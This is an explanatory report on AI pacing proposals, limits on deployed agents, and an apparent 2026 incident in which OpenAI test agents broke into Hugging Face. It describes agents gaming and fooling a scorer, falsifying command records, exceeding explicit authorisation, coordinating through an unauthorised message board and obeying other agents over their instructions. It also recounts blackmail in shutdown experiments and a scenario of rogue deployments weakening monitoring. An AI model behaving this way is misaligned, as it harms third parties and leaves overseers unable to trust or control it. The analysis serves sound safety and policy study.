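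He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

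Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute first asked for a pause. He compared studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

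### Five rules for frontier companies

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what he wanted Congress to pass. His proposal has five parts:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers with a government licence, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
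3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

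The first three parts would mostly help outsiders learn what is happening inside AI companies. The disclosure rule would probably have required OpenAI to tell the public about the German wiki that its agents overran. The fourth part is newer and fills a gap in rules about releases, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the fourth rule as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, though safety researchers may use it immediately. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 further technical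 staff to safety and security, and had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The Straits Times noted that 14 days is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends writing into law, and attributed the gap to pressure from investors. Olle Häggström, a critic who wants a full stop, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) described Amodei as offering to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

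In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time the waits would gain. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, modelled their effect on two milestones.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
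| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with a wide spread. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because a company's older models keep doing research while the new one is unused. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement had an effect of only two or three days, though it suspected this was slightly too low.

If the estimates are roughly right, the speed limit would not give Amodei the year or two he asked for in September. Even five months is less than half of the shorter period. The agency would have to make the wait much longer, or the fifth rule would have to provide most of the delay.

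### How this differs from a pause

Pacing limits the speed of AI development but, unlike a pause, lets it continue by default. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing how fast to go according to how well institutions are coping. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice, so opponents attack proposals that no one has made and supporters promise benefits that may never appear.

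Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. This position is compatible with Anthropic's June report if the company wants the world to be able to pause but doesn't want it to do so now, although his November wording is much less favorable to a pause than the report's.

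The difference shrinks when a rule depends on safety. Amodei's fifth rule would amount to an indefinite pause for a company whose safeguards never caught up, because that company could never train a stronger model. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman made a similar proposal on the same day as Amodei, according to VandeHei and Allen. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each one. PauseAI would set the limit at existing models, whereas the companies would keep building until they reached a later one.

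They would still have to agree on how to measure the distance. In November Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, so developers would promise not to go below an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

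Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, which labs rarely share, and said he was eager to work on common measures. But he pointed out that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

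A developer could also cheat on a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They would accept a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme, but they think other ways of pacing would work better.

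### Who gains from the alarm

David Sacks was no longer the White House's AI czar by September, but CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. That month he portrayed the alarm as a political ploy by the biggest companies and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Coxon publicly accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, so a staged resignation would have been an odd way to help the company.

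Sacks also repeated his charge of regulatory capture against the November plan. Some people who favour regulation share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to come up with the solution.

The details of Amodei's plan partly rebut the charge of regulatory capture. According to Parekh, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare start-ups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for limits on state laws and protection from lawsuits.

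A coordinated slowdown would still help the leading companies keep their lead over challengers with less effort, and a challenger would become subject to the rules just as it started to threaten them. The companies would also like predictable rules, which is self-interested but isn't regulatory capture. Nolan reported that in the two months before the July letter, the Trump administration had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, with few published rules.

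Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, made nearly the reverse accusation. He wrote that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This evidence fits badly with Sacks's theory, at least for OpenAI, because a company that wanted costly audits as a barrier to smaller rivals would have supported them. It seems more likely that OpenAI wants a slowdown in principle but dislikes many of the actual rules.

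Others suspect the alarm is marketing, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thought it would be foolish to ignore them. The 267 people who signed the July letter anonymously on its first day gained no personal publicity, and Coxon gave up his job.

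The harm to the companies so far is harder to see. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares dipped below their offer price of 83 dollars in the week before Amodei announced the delays. On the morning of the announcement they were up about 8%, at 98.85 dollars. One morning's trading is poor evidence of why investors bought, but they clearly didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. Extending it while OpenAI released a stronger model would hurt the company much more.

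## The case for deploying agents under strict limits

People in the fourth camp would keep releasing and using agents, but under the kind of rules that companies already apply to powerful software and to staff who handle money. They start with questions such as what a shop's customer-service agent may do tomorrow, which a speed limit on OpenAI or Anthropic would not settle. Their forecasts differ. The camp includes two computer scientists who think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and Microsoft, which expects superintelligence within a decade.

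### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) gave the camp its best-known slogan in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. The slogan is meant as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. Someone who doubts the prediction could still follow the advice for the agents on sale today.

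The prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. A lab may finish a stronger model in months, but a hospital or a bank has to find a use for it and then change how its staff work. In a set of slides on the same ideas, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. If he is right, there is time to write rules for each use.

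The prediction of slow adoption has held up better in some places than in others. Adoption was fast inside OpenAI, where agents were doing several workdays of work for each human workday by September 2026. But AI labs adopt AI unusually quickly, so their experience is weak evidence of how fast a hospital will change.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose borrowing methods of control from fields such as computer security, including "least privilege", or giving each user only the access the job requires. For catastrophic risks, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. These proposals don't amount to leaving AI alone. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend each other's work, points out that the paper's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

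Critics find the slogan that AI is "normal technology" too comforting. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens suspects that the essay behind the slogan is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and she considers progress on governance and alignment urgent. She mostly disputes the essay's prediction, though, and a shop that agreed with her would still have to decide how much money its agent may pay out.

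### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gives similar advice without assuming that AI is normal. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he points out that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code but cannot do this with a model. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. He proposes treating every frontier model, closed or open-weight, as an insider risk, which is the security term for the danger from people with legitimate access, whether they are dishonest, make a mistake or have their password stolen. A model can therefore be an insider risk without being malicious.

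His main technical point is that the controls must sit outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes the model's requests to its tools. The model can request anything, but another system should decide whether to carry out the request. A payment system that refuses large transfers will block them whether the model misread its instructions or a customer tricked it. No outside system enforced Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit.

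Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning in readable form, though he doesn't think anyone can rely on it yet. He encourages companies to use models to check each other, but he warns that this alone could produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque model watching another. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists his seven principles, one of which is that companies should promptly tell the people affected when a system fails. That rule would have required OpenAI to warn the moderator of DseWiki.

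In November Nadella repeated the argument at a bank's event in Sydney. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares an agent to a brilliant analyst who still doesn't get signing rights on the company's main account. Neely, who advises companies, doesn't see this as a reason to slow adoption. He wants firms to adopt agents the way a bank hires staff, giving each one an identity and limited authority, and recording everything it does.

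Microsoft would profit from this advice because it sells much of the software that companies use to manage identities and permissions. The advice may still be sound, and much of it predates AI agents.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, 2026, covers the model itself. Microsoft's models would have to stay within the task an operator sets, accept shutdown by authorised people and hold any agents they delegate work to under limits at least as strict as their own (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). They would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). This rule is aimed at reward hacking, since an agent that finished its task by breaking into a server would have failed.

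The draft has not changed any model yet. Microsoft planned to revise it by the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code would bind only Microsoft's own models, not the others the company hosts. The code predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks in the next decade (*Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, MediaPost, 2026), which makes it odd to rely on training alone. Nadella's essay addresses this problem by telling companies to assume that an attacker has already taken over the model.

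One of the code's red lines could backfire by hindering investigations of attacks. Gibson reports that the models may never supply exploit code and that operators cannot override this rule. Similar refusals had already delayed Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack.

### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day. Fifty are for more than £100, and the other 950 come to about £30,000. An agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether to pay and sends the money. The shop could limit the agent in six ways, most of which would have helped in at least one of the earlier product failures.

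| Measure | Rule for the refund agent | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | It can read orders and refund the card that paid, and nothing else | Replit: the agent could not have deleted the live database |
| Spending caps | £100 per order and £35,000 a day | The £1,426 catering order by an OpenClaw agent in Manchester |
| Human approval | A member of staff confirms any refund above £100 | The catering order and the Replit deletion |
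| Logs | The payment system records every request and payment, and the agent cannot edit the record | Replit: Lemkin could have checked the agent's reports, some of which he called fake |
| Stop control | A manager can cut off the agent's access at any moment | None clearly, because the damage came before anyone noticed |
| Named person | The head of customer service sets the limits and answers for mistakes | Possibly the exposure of user data at Meta |

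Least access is the most dependable of the six because it works even when the agent is wrong and nobody is watching. It is harder to apply to agents that use the open web. The OpenClaw user who wanted to book a gym class had to let his agent reach the gym's website, and an agent that can open a booking page can also look for weaknesses in the system behind it.

The caps have to apply to each order and each day, because with only a limit on each payment, the agent could send a £300 refund in three parts. The daily cap has to be somewhat higher than a normal day's refunds, so it reduces fraud without preventing it. A customer who discovered a phrase that made the agent approve everything could take about £5,000 before payments stopped.

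Human approval is usually meant for actions that can't be undone, which includes most refunds because a shop can rarely get the money back. Taken literally, the rule would require staff to check all 1,000 daily refund requests, which would take 33 hours a day at two minutes each. Checking only the 50 largest would take an hour and 40 minutes. The shop could also hold the small payments until the evening, so that staff could cancel them if they noticed something strange. In either case, the payment system has to enforce the rule.

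Logs prevent nothing unless someone reads them, as Anthropic's late discovery of its break-ins showed. Logs can also leak, as Gaskell's did, so the refund agent should have no way to read or send the full log.

A stop control also takes some design. If a manager cuts the agent off after it records a refund but before it pays, the customer may get nothing, or may be refunded twice when the agent restarts. The system should finish or cancel the current payment before removing the agent's access. Someone must also be willing to use the control, and OpenAI's staff were unwilling to after the alert on June 27.

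That is partly why the shop needs a named person. This person must have the power to lower the caps or stop the agent, or they would only be there to take the blame. Neely suggests that companies list every agent on a register of who may do what, but most companies don't have one. At Meta, where the agent only gave advice, a person responsible for the user data might have caught the mistake if the engineer had needed their consent.

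Some governments recommend much the same measures. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define when a person must approve its actions. The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing "high-risk" systems be able to stop them and be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, though a refund agent would probably fall outside that category.

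### Inattention and lost gains

The usual objection to human approval is that people stop paying attention. A shop employee who has approved 49 sensible refunds may not read the fiftieth, and then the shop is paying for a check that no longer catches errors. Supporters can reply that a shop should ask for few approvals and test the people who give them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag. The shop could add a false refund claim every day and see who approves it. Its caps and access limits would also still apply when staff weren't paying attention.

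People who want rapid autonomy object that limits remove the gains from using agents. For refunds this is mostly wrong, since 95% of the requests go through without human involvement. The objection is stronger for agents that write software or manage projects, which are useful largely because they can reach many systems. An agent that must ask for access to each new file would save a programmer little time.

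Supporters would widen an agent's limits as it builds a good record, as an employer does with a new hire. How long this takes depends on how rare the feared mistake is. As a rule of thumb, after a run of cases with no serious error, a business can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below three divided by the number of cases. The refund agent would need 3,000 error-free cases, or three days' work, to show a rate below one in 1,000. But in Anthropic's tests, unauthorised access occurred in about one run in 23,500. Ruling out a rate that high would take 70,500 error-free cases, or about ten weeks at this shop, and the count would start again whenever the supplier changed the model.

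A trial period is therefore good at finding common mistakes but not rare disasters. The shop could raise the cap from £100 to £200 after a good month, but it would need much stronger evidence before giving the agent access to every customer's bank details.

### Agents that resist limits, and agents without any

Supporters of a pause would say that all of this assumes the limits hold. Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and relies on containment. OpenAI also relied on containment for its test agents, but they escaped, whether because they were misaligned or because the testing was careless. The controls around a model are also software, and a model skilled at hacking may find their flaws before the engineers do.

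The refund agent is a much easier case because it can only request an order record or a payment, and it has no terminal for running code. An agent that writes software needs far more access, and the companies that build frontier models give their own agents the most freedom. Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, but nobody can be sure it will be ready before those models are. His approach is convincing for today's shops and offices, but much less so for a lab testing its strongest model.

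The limits also bind only the companies that adopt them. Nadella's rules cover an open-weight model when a business runs it on its own systems, but a criminal can download the same model and ignore the rules. Neely cites a November account by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of a cyberattack. He calls it the first known attack that an agent carried out from start to finish. With no person directing it, the agent read security patches, worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed and broke into a server.

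Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, and the shop example shows how it could work. Fraudsters could use agents to send thousands of invented complaints with generated photos of broken goods. The daily cap would limit the loss whether the shop's agent had malfunctioned or an outsider's agent had fooled it. Resilience helps organisations that can afford good defences. DseWiki had one moderator deleting pages by hand, and sites like it will depend on the limits other people put on their agents.

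## Do the incidents show misaligned agents or careless testing?

People who agree on the facts of the summer's incidents disagree about what caused them. Some say the agents were misaligned because they pursued a goal by means their developers never wanted, and that more capable agents will do so more effectively. Others say companies tested carelessly, running capable hacking tools with reduced safeguards and poor monitoring, then blamed the software for what people had done. If careless testing explains the break-ins, better sandboxes and more alert staff should prevent most future ones, as supporters of strict limits hope. If the models are the problem, containment has to improve as fast as they do, which is one reason to want a pause or a slowdown.

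The argument about misalignment depends mostly on OpenAI's agents, which knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task. Anthropic's models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation, and a model that attacks a company it believes to be fictional is doing roughly what its testers asked.

### The word "rogue"

Many headlines used the word "rogue", including Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) in Time magazine. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait and obscures important issues.

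He has a point about responsibility, because people at OpenAI chose to run the test without the usual filters and restarted it after the agents had caused an outage. The word "rogue" makes OpenAI sound like the victim of an employee who turned against it. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who described OpenAI's July announcement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hutchins added that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, because hacking is a crime only if done knowingly and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

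Moody does not think the incidents are harmless. He also describes how agents on the German wiki imitated an administrator by registering the administrator's username with one Latin letter swapped for a Cyrillic lookalike. Misalignment doesn't require software to resent anyone or want freedom, so someone can reject the word "rogue" and still think the agents were misaligned. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made the opposite complaint to Moody's, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

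### OpenAI's four causes

OpenAI found four patterns of misalignment behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It traced several of these to its own training.

In one case of reward hacking, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its answer and received a high score. In its written reasoning, it had considered whether this was a "grading integrity issue", then concluded that it was fine. OpenAI's technical report describes another agent that had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, although its interface had no way to set one. The agent took full control of its machine and changed the time. Rewarding such behaviour can make it more common. OpenAI found that agents probed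 off-limits infrastructure more often as one of the training runs for its unreleased model progressed.

The agents' persistence made the cheating worse. ExploitGym, the hacking test, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents with more time were more likely to join the board.

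Many of these tasks may have no legitimate solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot break into 30 to 40% of the targets in the required way. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted correct answers regardless of how agents got them.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their answers, and breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

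OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training. It teaches its models to share work through an official tool, and some of them learned to improvise when that tool was switched off. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly level during the training run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents did not have to break in to create the first message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared login for its package service and they used it to leave each other notes.

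The board also changed what agents were trying to do. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. It had no good reason to think an unknown agent could permit it to attack a company.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is too generous, because the same conditions had been present for two months. On May 8 an agent without internet access tried to get online through the package service because it had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive. On May 13 an agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to search for a missing protein file. Neither task had anything to do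 with hacking. In late June agents took administrator-level control of the package service.

The careless-testing reading explains why nobody stopped the incidents. The staff who answered the June 27 alert knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board or understand its importance. Better alignment would not have fixed that communication failure between staff and leaders.

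### What safeguards would have changed

The best evidence for careless testing comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the attack to measure how often a model compromised infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

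So the same agents would probably have behaved much better inside a public product. The size of the improvement is less certain. The hundredfold drop is what the safeguards can achieve, not their average effect, and OpenAI, which reported it, sells the products. OpenAI had locked away the unreleased model that led the attack, so it may have run at least some of these experiments on other models.

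Even if safeguards cut the rate of attacks a hundredfold, there would still be a problem at scale. If 3 in 100 agents attacked infrastructure under test conditions, 300 in a million would do so on the same kind of task with the safeguards on.

The experiment is also compatible with the misalignment reading, because it shows that instructions and outside checks can restrain a model, but not that the model would behave well without them. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and people who download the open-source models won't get ChatGPT's safeguards.

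### What the agents knew and wanted

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research (Wijk et al.) provides the most direct evidence of misalignment. It reports that the prompt instructed agents to use one specific flaw in their target and warned that any other approach would fail. The attack on Hugging Face therefore went against explicit instructions.

The agents often recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI quotes one that considered the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but put solving the task first. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that concluded the hacking was an intended part of the task.

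A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that leads to its actions, but the reasoning here is better evidence than the Replit agent's confession, because the agents wrote it before they acted and nobody had accused them of anything. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so the models have less incentive to write what a grader would reward. Careless testing can explain why an agent was able to reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain as well why agents carried on after writing that they shouldn't.

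Some agents did refuse. One saw that others were taking over Hugging Face's machines, called it "clearly unethical" and wrote that it would not join in. In another case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped it. The second agent had already found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and soon developed the first successful attack on the company's servers. The models' training against causing harm had some effect, but ethical concerns rarely stopped the hacking.

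No agent reported the attack to a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered reporting what others were doing. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to contact anyone. A company could easily give agents a way to report such behavior, but it would also have to train them to use it.

Wijk and colleagues found that most agents in the attack already had a way to produce the test answers and wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had earlier described the goal as stealing test solutions. Of the 100 agents the investigators examined from the busiest hour of recruitment, about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A model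 classified the agents, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. The disagreement is fairly small, since stealing an answer and tricking the scorer are both ways to get an unearned pass. Neither account describes agents that set out to harm Hugging Face as an end in itself.

But some agents went beyond trying to pass their own tests. Coordinating agents recruited others with little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. One agent with a large budget remaining weighed its chances and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help once its run was over. This behaviour fits well with OpenAI's explanation that teamwork learned in training had carried over to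 situations where it was inappropriate.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 20% showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands or their results. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and showed only rare, weak signs of trying to evade people. However, human investigators read the same transcripts, so more successful fakes would have misled them too.

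### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could examine. The agreed questions also did not cover whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. Those questions matter most for deciding whether the incidents show misaligned agents or careless testing.

The investigators could not run the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They could read what it had written but could not test how it would have acted with a solvable task or a stricter prompt. The Decoder reported that METR had proposed much broader access for outside investigators, who would be able to run every model involved, search the training data and, for the most thorough inquiries, see what happened when parts of that data were removed.

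Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the attackers. According to Perrigo, the researchers warned that relying on Sol could weaken their investigation.

The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, Sol's summary did not make clear that one agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. A bias in the agents' favour would tend to hide misconduct, so it is a poor reason to doubt the damaging findings. But Wijk and colleagues also warn that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the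 agents were, so claims about a powerful collective need more caution than the finding that agents knew they were out of bounds.

OpenAI's right to redact the text put pressure on the investigators, who acknowledge that they also worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this worry affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

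There are also reasons to trust the report. According to the report, OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The company twice invited the investigators back, extending a planned two-day visit to six days, and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. Much of what they found is embarrassing to OpenAI. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote that week, but weak evidence of how common such conduct is.

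### Cases from other companies and earlier experiments

Other companies' agents have also acted against their users' wishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, in some cases agents broke out of test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

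The incidents are spread across companies, so it is hard to blame them on one badly run laboratory or one contractor. But METR was looking for bad behaviour, and a list of cases does not show how many runs went well. Forty-four incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs, but in a hundred million they would suggest that agents nearly always do what their users intend.

Experiments had produced similar conduct a year before the break-ins. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Direct instructions against such conduct reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

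Sceptics could fairly call that scenario contrived, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals and knew of no such case in real use. The models are also old by now. The 2026 attack was more realistic in that the agents damaged a real company, but they were only trying to pass a test, and nobody had threatened to replace them.

Later work at Anthropic suggests developers can change this kind of behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved test scores, but did not help in separate audits.

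That difference matters for OpenAI's fixes. The company is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is broken. If the lessons carry over only to similar situations, the next model might leave package services alone but misbehave in a situation nobody thought to test. OpenAI says its priority is developing general methods that work against unforeseen forms of misalignment.

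### What would separate the two readings

In the Hugging Face case, both readings are largely right. Misalignment best explains why agents tried to get around their limits, and careless testing why they succeeded and why it took so long to stop them. A securely isolated test might have kept the same agents inside OpenAI's systems, and agents that gave up on broken tasks might not have left even a poorly secured sandbox. People were responsible in either case, since OpenAI's staff designed both the training and the test.

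The two readings differ more in what they imply about future incidents. If carelessness was the main cause, break-ins should become very rare once companies fix their tests, and should almost never happen in ordinary use with full safeguards. If misalignment was the main cause, agents should sometimes behave the same way in ordinary work, and more capable agents should be harder to catch.

Companies could test whether misaligned agents or careless testing is to blame by giving a model only solvable tasks, with an easy way to report any that seem broken, and seeing whether it still cheats. They could repeat the experiment with each stronger model while keeping the safeguards the same. They could also publish how often agents overstep their limits per million ordinary runs, which would be more informative than another list of incidents.

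The evidence from ordinary use is thin so far. It is unclear which safeguards were on when the OpenClaw agent broke into the gym's system. The other agent used someone else's login to search for a protein file during an ordinary research task, but it was still in training. Both cases suggest that agents can misbehave without being asked to hack, but they don't show how a well-protected product would behave.

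Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, expects the problem to get much worse. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, and was surprised to find more than a thousand cooperating. She wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that began with the AI company itself. She also thought that within about six months, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside a company without its knowledge. Such a group might bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research.

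She argues that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and that a group that did try could be much harder to find. This is a serious concern, but "halfway" is only a feeling, because nobody knows how to measure the distance. The July agents got in each other's way, misunderstood the scorer and never found a general way to fool it. The attack faded after many of their runs ended at once on July 12, which they had not prepared for. A takeover would also require many more steps, each of which could fail.

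Cotra was predicting what agents would be capable of by about the end of February 2027, not that a takeover would happen by then. If a company found a hidden group of agents that had survived full monitoring, it would be very hard to blame careless testing. Finding no such group would be harder to interpret, because the monitoring might have missed one.

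## How far do users and companies trust agents to act alone?

Companies and consumers already have to decide how much to leave to agents, although nobody has published good figures on how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. What they let agents do is better evidence of trust than their general opinions about AI. But nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, and companies that sell agents or advice about them paid for many of those surveys.

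### Changes to live software

Letting an agent change production software, the live version that customers use, is a good test of trust because mistakes affect customers immediately. Many companies check an agent's work with automated evaluations, which score it without human review, and some let the agent proceed if it passes. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they already allowed some production changes on automated results alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% said so.

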